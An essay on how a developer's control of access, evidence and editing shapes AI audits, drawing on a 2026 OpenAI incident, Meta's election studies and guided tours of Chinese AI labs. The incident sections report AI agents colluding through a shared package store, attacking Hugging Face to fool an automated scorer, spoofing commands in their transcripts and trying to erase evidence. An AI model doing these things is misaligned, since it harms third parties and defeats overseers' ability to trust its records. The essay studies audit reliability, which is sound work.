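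Limiting access to what the original question requires works badly when an audit turns up something unexpected. Suppose an auditor is testing Larkspur's fraud filters and notices that the model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test. Her original question required only queries, but she now needs training records and earlier versions of the model. Larkspur can truthfully reply that neither is necessary for an audit of fraud filters. An auditor with employee-like access could examine them herself. One with narrower access should at least be able to ask for more and publish the answer, as Transluce can at OpenAI.

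## Whether a developer's choice of evidence changes the findings

An auditor can have the right kind of access and still see only the records the company selected. She can rarely tell how that selection affects her findings, because she never sees the rest. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is an exception. The investigators began with records OpenAI had selected, received more on two later occasions, and published a timeline of what they understood at each point.

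### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible exercises found that they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages that OpenAI kept for its agents. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

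In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, The Decoder reported. The outside team found that they had done it mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating.

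### The terms of the investigation

The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could study the agents' logs only in its offices. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

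OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair given how many of the exercises were impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame to ExploitGym.

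The main model, a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the rest. The team could not run the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The same restriction therefore applied to insiders and outsiders, but it resulted from OpenAI's decision.

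OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the team read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI's stated reasons were that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. Hugging Face's own account supports the July 13 date, but the team had no mandate to check the June 26 date.

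The end date affected at least one finding. Many agents wanted to delete the evidence of their cheating from their records. METR found no case in which one succeeded by July 13, but over the next six days agents broke further into OpenAI's computer systems, which could have given them new ways to do it. The finding covers only one week in July, and METR can't rule out that agents succeeded later.

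### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The team's main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Most were extremely long. The table follows the timeline METR published with its findings.

| Stay | Evidence | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first; later about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence, because it did not know how complete the data were |
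| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full set of entries | The main kinds of messages, and how agents reasoned about ethics; still very unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all | The order of the agents' large joint projects, who assigned work to whom, and how agents faked parts of their own records |

OpenAI assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the weaknesses the agents exploited. On August 3 the team proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if the team could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer. After the second stay, the team warned in its draft that the transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the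 activity. OpenAI repeated the team's check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to see a fuller set.

OpenAI deserves credit for that, since it could have published on August 12 with a caveat about missing data. The report would then have contained much less, because several of the findings that attracted the most attention date from the third stay or depend on it. One is that agents "spoofed" commands, so that a transcript shows an agent running one command when it had run another. The team found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests, but they affected the records that investigators were reading.

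The team had also misread the word "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third stay it learned that this was a name, usually that of one particular agent. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The earlier drafts, written before the team knew this, can hardly have described the agent's role properly.

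Other findings seem to have held up. The team searched both the smaller and the larger set for attempts to deceive humans and concluded that such attempts were rare and mostly weak.

### More data or more time?

By the third stay the team had many more transcripts than at the start, but it had also had more time, so it is hard to say what the extra transcripts contributed. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could process text, from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. Cotra told The New York Times (in a story reprinted by The Indian Express) that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days.

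The second stay improved the findings mostly because it gave the team more time. The team had the same transcripts as before, and used the two days to decode files, estimate when each action took place and search every transcript systematically. But the data were partly new in practice, because the full set of messages had arrived late on the last day of the first stay.

More data probably mattered most for understanding how the agents cooperated. To follow an exchange between two agents, an investigator needs both agents' transcripts. If she has 30% of the activity, and having one side of an exchange makes her no more likely to have the other, she can see both sides of only 9% of exchanges. With 90% of the activity, she can see both sides of 81%. Two more days with the first 285 transcripts would not have supplied the missing ones.

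If spoofed commands were as common in the first 285 transcripts as in the full set, about 20 of those transcripts contained one. METR's early searches could easily have missed them, since one of the main searches looked for deception aimed at humans, while the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. METR writes that its first search for deception did not pick up the spoofing, and that it found the first examples through follow-up analysis. It then designed a search for tampering and ran it on all the transcripts. This suggests that METR found the spoofing because it had more time and a better search question, and that the extra transcripts mainly showed how common the spoofing was.

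One investigation cannot show how much each factor contributes. A cleaner test would give one team evidence the developer selected and another team a random sample of the same size. Both teams would have the same number of days. Nobody has run this test at an AI developer.

### How the team checked for missing records

An auditor cannot normally count the records she hasn't received, but the team could because it had two separate sets of evidence about the same events. Every message on the board must have had an author, so if the team had all the relevant transcripts, it should be able to trace any message to the agent that wrote it.

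The team drew 100 messages at random from the period and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. On the second stay, 15 of the 100 messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three of these. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then checked around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The estimate of roughly 30% is that figure adjusted for some authors that the search had missed.

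On the third stay, the team repeated the test with 100 new messages and the full set of transcripts. It traced 93 messages to the exact actions that produced them. It linked six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off too early or part of it was lost. The remaining message had no identifiable author. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim of "at least 95%", because with one miss in 100, the true share of messages with no identifiable author could be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. Many transcripts had small gaps, so METR estimated that it could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

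This is an excellent check, and other auditors should use it wherever a company keeps two independent records of the same events. At Larkspur, an auditor could draw 100 entries from the building's door log and ask to see the matching work records. But the check would not reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the message board, and it does not cover events outside the agreed dates. OpenAI also supplied the messages itself. It had copied them on July 20, after agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete some. METR thinks agents probably did not do this on a scale that matters.

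### What a chosen sample can hide

Suppose 1% of a developer's transcripts show some dangerous behaviour. An auditor who draws 285 transcripts at random from a very large collection has about a 6% chance of missing it entirely (0.99 multiplied by itself 285 times). With 1,300 transcripts, that chance falls to about two in a million. If the behaviour appears in only one transcript in a thousand, the chance of missing it is 75% with 285 transcripts and 27% with 1,300. The auditor can therefore decide how rare a behaviour she needs to catch and ask for enough transcripts to make missing it unlikely.

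As with Larkspur's training episodes, these calculations don't work if the developer chooses the sample. If it selects 285 items out of 10,000 and none shows the behaviour, the other 9,715 could all show it. The auditor can rule out almost nothing from the numbers alone, and has to rely on what she knows about how and why the developer chose those items.

A developer's choice of evidence can mislead an auditor even when the developer is honest. OpenAI designed its first search to find the intrusion, but the search missed the agents that wrote most of the messages about it. The reason is unclear. The later search took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address, and it returned 1,196 from the two models. OpenAI had listed the same address among the signs it looked for in the first search, so that search must have covered fewer records or applied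 some further condition. Selecting transcripts by suspicious words can also inflate an estimate, and an auditor who used such a selection to estimate what share of all agents had joined the attack would probably get too high a number.

The third set of transcripts was more trustworthy because the rule for selecting it could be stated in one sentence, and the team had proposed a similar rule itself. A developer could make the evidence in any audit as trustworthy, with little risk to its secrets, by letting the auditor write and publish the search.

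### Evidence filtered by OpenAI's own model

The team left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts, picked out interesting passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team checked as much of this analysis as it could. The evidence that people saw had therefore been selected twice, first by OpenAI's search and then by an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

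Wijk told the Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it to look like routine diagnostics. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

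METR warns that, as a result, it may have described the agents too charitably or made them seem more impressive and well organised than they were. It did not notice the model lying but isn't confident that it would have. It also argues, convincingly, that a similar investigation in the time available would have been impossible without AI. The team could have guarded against this bias by rerunning the main searches with another company's model and comparing the results. OpenAI would have had to let another developer's model read its transcripts, which it might well have refused to do, or the team would have needed a model it could run on OpenAI's own machines.

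### Redactions and tone

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed, among other things, details of how the main model was trained and used, some figures, part of one agent's name, and part of the method the team used to estimate how much activity was missing. Readers can at least see where most of these redactions were made.

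The team's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations in the public version, and the team replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. This matters because several findings concern motive. Judging whether an agent attacked Hugging Face out of curiosity about the scorer or to help other agents depends on how one reads a few terse, ambiguous phrases. Readers of the public version can check the team's interpretation against the agents' own words only in the 30 published quotations.

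The team edited structure and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which came at least four times between August 2 and August 24. The redaction statement does not help readers judge these edits, because it covers information that OpenAI removed, and a softened sentence may contain all the same information. A short list of what changed at OpenAI's request would have been more useful.

METR admitted that it made some judgement calls with future access in mind, because it worried that developers in general might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. The worry is reasonable, since no law had obliged OpenAI to let outsiders in, and other developers were watching how that turned out. But a concern about future investigations affected a document that people read to find out what happened in this one. Few auditors would have admitted this. Given the admission, a sensible reader will assume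 that METR probably chose the milder wording where it had a choice.

### Critics and the team's defence

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, who told the Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has dealt with it. If he is right, the choice of dates limited the findings more than the choice of transcripts did. The team noticed that transcripts were missing and got most of them, but the later break-in stayed out of scope.

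Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the reliance on AI analysis and calls the result "not exactly a complete study". METR's own title describes the work as "brief". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that trade secrets don't justify such tight access terms, because outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their intellectual property. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel evidence.

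The team does not claim that its terms were ideal, and critics have drawn many of their points from its long, specific list of limitations. In its defence, the team says that OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming and that OpenAI set an "excellent precedent" by giving it over a thousand unredacted transcripts during a live investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson also spoke of an important precedent. The word makes sense for the data OpenAI eventually provided, but it fits the original offer of two days with a selection of 80 transcripts much less well.

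The best argument for the outside team is that it had restricted evidence and still told the public a good deal that OpenAI, which had all of the evidence, did not. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI covered the whole incident, from before the attack to the days after it, in less than half the length of the team's report. OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, and was astonished by the team's.

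### Meta's election studies

In an older example from social media research, Meta let outside academics reach their own conclusions from data it controlled. Around the 2020 US election, they worked with the company on studies of how Facebook affected people's politics. In some of the studies, the researchers changed what participants saw in their feeds. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics were unpaid and had "full operational and intellectual independence".

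Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, the project's official observer, followed the work throughout and published an assessment in *Science*. He judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but concluded that the project was not a model for future work, because the research was independent only "by permission from Meta" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

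His reason was that Meta held all the data and gave the researchers only certain kinds, though he said it mostly kept its promises, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. The academics had the final say over their papers' conclusions but no comparable say over which data they received.

Wagner also noticed that a company can influence the order in which findings appear. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Even if every paper was accurate, the public would hear the reassuring results before the others. Wagner suggested that one could read this as an attempt to make the lack of large effects the big news and so weaken the case for regulation.

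Other scientists later raised concerns about the evidence in a letter to *Science*. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* connects these concerns to the emergency "break glass" measures Meta had taken on its platforms to protect the election. If a company changes its platform while outsiders are studying it, they may measure a version that is less harmful than usual and correctly report that it does little harm. An AI developer would create the same problem if it tightened its monitoring only during an audit, and the auditor would need records from before the audit to notice the change.

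Meta's project had a safeguard that the investigation at OpenAI lacked, an observer who was not an author of the studies. This observer, Wagner, could describe how Meta had behaved without putting his own findings at risk. The investigators at OpenAI had to report on both the company's agents and its terms in the same document, which OpenAI could redact. A separate observer could have watched the four rounds of feedback and told readers whether the changes in tone had made the account more accurate or only more polite.

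## Whether guided visits shape what visitors report

The investigators at OpenAI could estimate how many transcripts they were missing. People who only visit a developer usually see no records and have to judge the company by what its staff say and show them. In late April 2026, a group of mostly American and British writers and researchers spent about nine days touring AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Several published accounts, so readers can compare their impressions of the same trip.

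### Who arranged the meetings and who spoke

Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media organised the trip, using his own contacts in China and those of Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert told Grace Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that arranging the trip took a few months of networking. He said the visitors drew up the itinerary and the companies decided whether to receive them.

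The companies also decided who would be in the room. Lambert described two to four communications or operations staff at a typical meeting and three to five at Alibaba, and some researchers had their managers with them. He thinks an American company would supervise its senior people the same way, and he is probably right. He said the companies agreed to the meetings because they want to look good to Western audiences, and that they say yes only to "the right researchers" for the same reason.

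Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, met people from eleven organisations in large conference rooms, over pizza and in hotel lobbies. Afra Wang (2026) recalls in *Mandate of AI* that every AI company the group visited before Unitree, a robot maker, held a long, ritualised question session in a conference room. But *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in China Chatbot, describes the meetings with Moonshot and Z.ai as "strikingly informal". Some companies may have offered both a formal session and a meal, but the three accounts of the same trip still give different impressions of something as simple as the setting.

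None of these three mentions a host reviewing the text before publication. The restrictions concerned attribution. Xu presents composite findings without naming labs because so many conversations were private, and Afra Wang declines to say which labs were guarded. Matt White, in *Eight Days in China*, says many of his conversations were discreet. Anonymity protects people who spoke frankly, but a reader who doubts a claim often can't tell which company it concerns, and no company has much reason to correct it.

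### What they saw, what they heard and what anyone can check

The table separates what visitors saw from what hosts told them. A dash means the accounts describe no direct observation or no statement from hosts.

| Claim | What visitors saw | What hosts told them | What documents can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students do much of the core work | Researchers mostly in their twenties | Interns stay for a year or two, with full access to data and systems | Author lists and job postings could confirm part of it |
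| Labs depend on Nvidia chips | – | They want more of them; some spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models | Job postings support the reliance on Nvidia |
| Labs release their models openly | – | Some are committed to it; others prefer to keep models above a trillion parameters to themselves | Published weights show what a lab released, but not why |
| Staff work very long hours | White saw about six engineers at one lab on a holiday weekend; Xu describes people working overtime through a holiday | – | Only the companies' own logs |

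The claim about chips holds up best. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert describes "desperation" for Nvidia's products. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed more than 1,600 job postings at six Chinese AI companies and found that the labs still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. The postings are good independent support because a company has to describe its real systems to recruit people who can use them.

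The travellers drew different conclusions from the shortage. Kai Williams, who was on the trip, wrote in Understanding AI (*A big lesson of my China visit*) that a lack of computing power is holding Chinese AI back. Another traveller's newsletter carried a headline saying that American sanctions had created their toughest competitor. A politician could cite the first to defend export controls and the second to attack them. Visitors to a Shanghai conference in July heard something in between. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

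White writes that every lab he visited treated open models as a default and not a strategic choice, an account close to what a communications department would want a visitor to write. Xu, however, heard labs weigh openness against revenue, and ByteDance, which the other labs fear most, keeps its leading model closed. White's heading puts open source "in the DNA", and China Chatbot attributes nearly the same phrase to a non-technical employee at one of the companies, though White may well have arrived at this common expression himself.

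Lambert heard "nothing but respect for peers" when he talked to researchers off the record. White heard about two teams at one company that hid results from each other before an internal demonstration. A commenter on Lambert's Interconnects essay, who claimed to work at one of the labs, wrote that tribalism was real and that people perhaps "did not want to show it to a visitor". The commenter is anonymous and may not work at a lab, but White's story also suggests tribalism.

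### One sentence, two meanings

Nearly all the visitors noticed that researchers had little to say about the economic or social effects of AI, but they disagreed about how to explain it. In his original essay, Lambert attributed this to "extreme humility". On May 7 he corrected the passage, writing that these researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

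Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, rejects temperament as the explanation. In her view, the state decides such questions, and researchers have good reason to avoid them in front of foreigners who are taking notes. When several researchers defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could replace them, Xu thought they spoke with wonder, while Wang thought they were giving the safest answer they could.

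Nobody could have settled this by listening more closely, because each visitor interpreted the sentence heard on the visit using what they already knew about China.

The same caution applies when visitors hear nothing about government influence. Lambert found "certainly no hints" that the top levels of government influenced technical decisions about the models. But Afra Wang reports that one founder told the group his company had to buy Huawei chips and didn't use them. Buying chips is not a decision about a model's design, so Lambert could still be right. However, China Chatbot points out that the formal conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions. If visitors couldn't ask about political pressure, hearing nothing about it is weak evidence that there was none.

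Agreement among the travellers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Xu borrows Wang's phrase "monastic intensity" for the researchers' devotion to their work. Wang thanks Lambert for reading her draft, and China Chatbot thanks Wang for comments and Xu for remembering a crucial conversation. This help probably improved the essays, but it makes the travellers' shared claim that Chinese researchers care mainly about the technology closer to one observation than to five separate ones.

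Visitors who asked different questions emphasized different things in their reports. Technicians at Moonshot told the spring group that safety research was "overrated", and White found safety staff at most labs but little talk of long-term dangers. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, spent two weeks in Beijing and Shanghai in July. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports far more work on AI safety and governance than Westerners usually assume. Both reports can be accurate, because Labenz was describing the country as a whole and the spring group had mostly met people who build models.

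### How an honest visitor can go wrong

The hosts in these accounts were, as China Chatbot puts it, "doing their best to make a favorable impression", and the group met only a few people at each company. If 20 of the 200 researchers at Larkspur, the invented developer, had serious worries about its safety work, a visitor who met four researchers chosen at random would have about a 35% chance of meeting at least one of them, but the chance could be zero if Larkspur chose the four.

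Rehearsal affects what visitors see. At the Shanghai conference, Labenz offered his hand to a walking robot and noticed that the woman operating it remotely was behind it, shaking her head. A human magician had spent six weeks training another robot to perform a magic trick, which the organisers scheduled once in four days. At Unitree, the spring group watched humanoid robots dance in a hall that had recently hosted the German chancellor. Afra Wang, who had expected just another product demonstration, felt something closer to awe. Her reaction is good evidence of what the robots can do when everything is ready, but she could not have learned from the show how often they fall.

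Visitors also behave like guests. Xu thought some labs might be using smuggled chips, but the group did not challenge its hosts about it because "we had no interest in being naughty guests". One researcher entertained the visitors for two days while running a fever. After such hospitality, it is hard to ask a host whether his employer breaks the law, and harder to write something that will get him into trouble.

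Some visitors also want to come back. Lambert told Shao that meeting the labs now would make it possible to discuss more sensitive issues with them later. When critics said this was no way to visit China, he replied, "How do you expect to get in the door without being nice?" White has spent several years building relationships with Chinese developers and also hosts them at conferences. Both men are open about this, and there is no sign that either dropped a finding to protect a friendship, though a reader could not tell if a visitor had.

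Financial ties can also matter. The South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals* (2026), written after a tour of labs and technology companies in Shanghai and Hangzhou, quotes the head of model safety at Ant Group and discloses that Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, which owns the newspaper.

The hosts can benefit no matter what the visitors write. The Beijing News covered the spring trip and quoted an unnamed source who had met the group. According to China Chatbot, the source thought the visitors had less practical technical experience than Chinese developers, but saw a good chance to "spread the influence of Chinese AI large-scale models overseas" and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt the models.

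### The delegation that companies would not see

Less than three months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also asked for meetings. It is a very different group, which advises the US Congress on how economic ties with China affect national security. On July 18, USCC (2026) announced that a bipartisan delegation was leaving for its first trip to China since 2019. The delegation visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai and met diplomats, Chinese officials, think tanks and people from industry.

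Mike Kuiken, the USCC's vice chair, said in *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026) that the delegation had failed to secure many of the meetings it sought, including some with leading technology companies, and called this "itself a data point". The statement doesn't name the companies. World Journal's *美鷹派USCC代表團訪中被冷遇 科企集體拒見*, which relies partly on other outlets, lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that declined. If the list is right, Alibaba and DeepSeek declined to meet the Commission after their staff had met the spring visitors.

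The companies had reasons not to talk to the Commission. Wang Su (2026) notes in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, published on a Chinese state-run news site, that the Commission had urged Washington in 2025 to tighten controls on technology exports. David Zhang, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, told reporters that companies expected the Commission to take their words out of context and use them to justify further sanctions. The Commission also has no power to relax controls, so a company had little to gain from talking to it.

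Politics had also changed between the two trips. The delegation arrived as the US was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The spring group might also have had a colder welcome in July, so comparing the two trips doesn't show how much difference it made who was asking.

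Kuiken is right that the refusals are informative, but they show how the companies saw the Commission and almost nothing about how the companies build or control their models. The larger problem for readers is that people who are refused a visit can't report on one. If companies admit people who may improve their reputation and turn away people who may damage it, published accounts will be favourable on average even if every visitor is fair.

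### Inspections with and without warning

Would a surprise visit be more reliable? Other fields have tested this, with results that seem to conflict.

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a randomised trial in Denmark. The researchers invited all the country's public hospitals, and 23 (77%) agreed to take part. Twelve received an unannounced survey and 11 an announced one. Nine trained surveyors judged the hospitals on 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety, producing about 16,000 usable measurements. The unannounced surveys found 0.6 percentage points less non-compliance than the announced ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points less to 1.3 points more. The trial therefore found no benefit from unannounced surveys and makes a large one unlikely.

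The US Food and Drug Administration used to give Indian drug manufacturers weeks or months of notice before inspecting plants that sell medicines to Americans. In 2014 it began a pilot programme in India with little or no notice. Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to nearly 16%). The agency ended the pilot in 2015.

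The Indian evidence is weaker because the agency did not randomize. Its inspectors may also have become more suspicious at the same time, because Ranbaxy, a large Indian manufacturer, had pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included making false statements about its drugs. But the difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two countries.

How much the hosts could change after the warning matters more. A hospital can tidy its wards and update its binders in a few weeks, but it cannot easily change how hundreds of nurses and doctors work. A factory that invents test results can use the same weeks to make its records consistent and get rid of the samples that contradict them. It also has a stronger motive, because it can lose access to the American market after a bad inspection. The Danish hospitals had volunteered for the trial, so even those in the surprise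 group knew that surveyors might come. Unannounced checks exposed a great deal in Gujarat too, where auditors were inventing pollution readings.

An AI developer would struggle to rewrite months of system logs before an auditor arrived, at least without leaving traces. It can easily rehearse a demonstration, choose researchers who will make a good impression and keep others away from visitors. Advance notice should therefore distort a visitor's report more than that of an auditor who reads the logs.

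### Reporters who travelled with the troops

Reporters who covered the 2003 invasion of Iraq from inside military units lived with the soldiers for weeks and depended on them for transport and protection. Unannounced visits would not have reduced that dependence, and the reporters already saw plenty that nobody had staged.

Michael Pfau and colleagues (2004), in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, compared articles from four large American newspapers in the opening days of the Iraq war. Embedded reporters wrote more favourably about the military than other reporters did. Andrew Lindner (2009), in *Among the Troops*, analysed 742 articles that 156 print journalists wrote in the first six weeks, comparing embedded reporters with those based in Baghdad and those who moved around independently. The embedded reporters relied heavily on soldiers as sources, wrote more about soldiers'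 experiences, and gave less attention to the war's effects on Iraqi civilians.

Neither study assigned reporters at random. Editors may have sent different kinds of people to the units, and reporters sympathetic to the military may have been keener to go. Reporters may also have written differently out of gratitude to the soldiers who protected them. But location alone could produce much of the pattern, because a reporter in an armoured vehicle sees soldiers all day and meets few local families. Even if her reports are accurate, they can contribute to a one-sided picture of the war.

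Reporters in Baghdad saw far more of the damage to civilians, but the Iraqi government monitored their work. An editor who wanted to cover the whole war needed reporters in both places.

This kind of distortion can occur even when the host is honest and nothing is rehearsed. The spring visitors to China spent most of their time with researchers, founders and communications staff, and their essays are mostly about what those people think. A visitor who had spent the same nine days with the workers who label training data, or with customers whose AI agents had gone wrong, would have written about different problems. Auditors based inside OpenAI or Anthropic also have a view limited by their position, but they can check their impressions against internal records.

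The Danish surveyors had another advantage over reporters and visitors because they had to give a verdict on all 113 indicators, including the dull ones. Someone writing an essay can choose what to mention, and is more tempted to describe a robot in ancient robes than a missing approval form.

### What documents leave out

Guided visits are still worth making, because companies also choose what to put in their documents, and a technical paper is partly an advertisement. Before joining a Stanford study programme in China in 2026, Lilian Chen had been reading Chinese labs' papers as "artifacts", with no sense of the people or institutions behind them.

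The most credible remarks the spring visitors heard were those that did not benefit the speaker. One was the founder's admission that his company bought Huawei chips without using them. China Chatbot asked the head of public relations at a Shenzhen company that sells AI toys and wearable devices how many AI products she had at home, and she had two fluffy toys and a translator. China's government wants AI to reach 70% penetration in key areas by 2027, but one person on the trip estimated that the true figure was "not even at 10 percent". None of these remarks proves much alone, but a company probably wouldn't have included the first two in a press release.

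Visitors can also learn facts that companies seldom publish. Some labs told Xu's group that for every five chips, they use three for research and one for each of the two main stages of training. Outsiders can't verify that split, but analysts can compare it with other evidence, such as how often a lab releases a large new model.

A visit can show an auditor where to look. In the spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone at one developer told the group that the main difficulty with its agents was stopping them from hacking websites. He also said his team had drawn on METR's work to build its safety framework. An auditor who heard the remark about hacking would know to ask for the agents' network logs, which she might not have thought to request from reading the company's papers.

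Since the trip, Lambert has been able to message Chinese researchers directly, while many of them have trouble getting visas to visit the US. These relationships may make his writing gentler. They also give him contacts few outsiders have, whom he can ask when a new model appears or a rumour spreads.

### A test for AI developers

No published experiment appears to have compared guided and unguided visits to AI developers. One would be feasible if about ten companies agreed to receive 32 small teams of visitors over a year. Each team would pass security checks before visiting a company it had no ties to.

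The organisers would draw lots to decide two features of each visit. The developer would learn the date either a month ahead or on the morning of the visit, and either the developer would choose the interviewees or the visitors would draw them at random from a staff list. Each of the four combinations would be used for eight visits.

Afterwards, every team would answer the same 40 questions about the company, such as whether any model was released last year without the required approval and whether staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. Another group would answer the same questions without visiting, using only public documents. An auditor with access to the records would have sealed the correct answers in advance. The main result would be the share of answers that were wrong in the developer's favour.

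Suppose that teams make such errors on 30% of questions when the developer picks the interviewees and on 15% when they are picked at random. If every answer were independent, about 120 answers on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a team that leaves with a favorable impression will tend to get many answers wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same visit, the study would need about 590 answers, or 15 visits, on each side, and the plan has 16.

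The organisers should also ask each team to name the three things it would investigate next, because the fixed questionnaire would miss such leads. The auditor should then check whether any of them points to a real problem.

Developers would know that someone would compare the visitors' answers with the records, so they might behave better than usual and make guided visits look more reliable than they are. The results also wouldn't cover companies that refused to join, just as the Danish trial didn't cover the seven or so hospitals that stayed out. They would still help anyone negotiating a visit. If choosing interviewees at random reduced errors and arriving unannounced did not, visitors would do better to ask for the staff list than to argue about the date. If the people who stayed at home did as well as the guided visitors, a developer's invitation would be worth accepting for the contacts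 and leads, but not as a way of checking its claims.

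## What makes an audit's conclusions credible

Readers can seldom repeat an audit of an AI developer, so they have to judge how likely they would be to see the same report if the developer's claim were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkspur's new model can break into a well-defended company network. An auditor who would detect this ability nine times out of ten if the model had it, and who never raises a false alarm, reports no evidence of it. The reader should then lower the estimate to about 2%.

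Suppose instead that Larkspur has editorial control, and that a company in its position would delete a bad finding half the time. The same words from the same auditor should lower the reader's estimate only to 12%. A hasty auditor who catches four dangerous models in ten, but whose findings nobody can delete, would lower it to 13%, so Larkspur's editorial control removes nearly all of the better auditor's advantage.

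### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor states the level with her conclusion so that readers know how much the conclusion depends on trusting the developer.

Suppose Larkspur claims that none of its models can break into a well-defended network, but it has an unannounced internal model that can. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks or months testing the announced model through an API, with the filters off, and reads the documents Larkspur gives her. She takes the company's statements largely at face value, so she will learn of the internal model only if Larkspur mentions it. She can honestly report on little beyond the system she tested.

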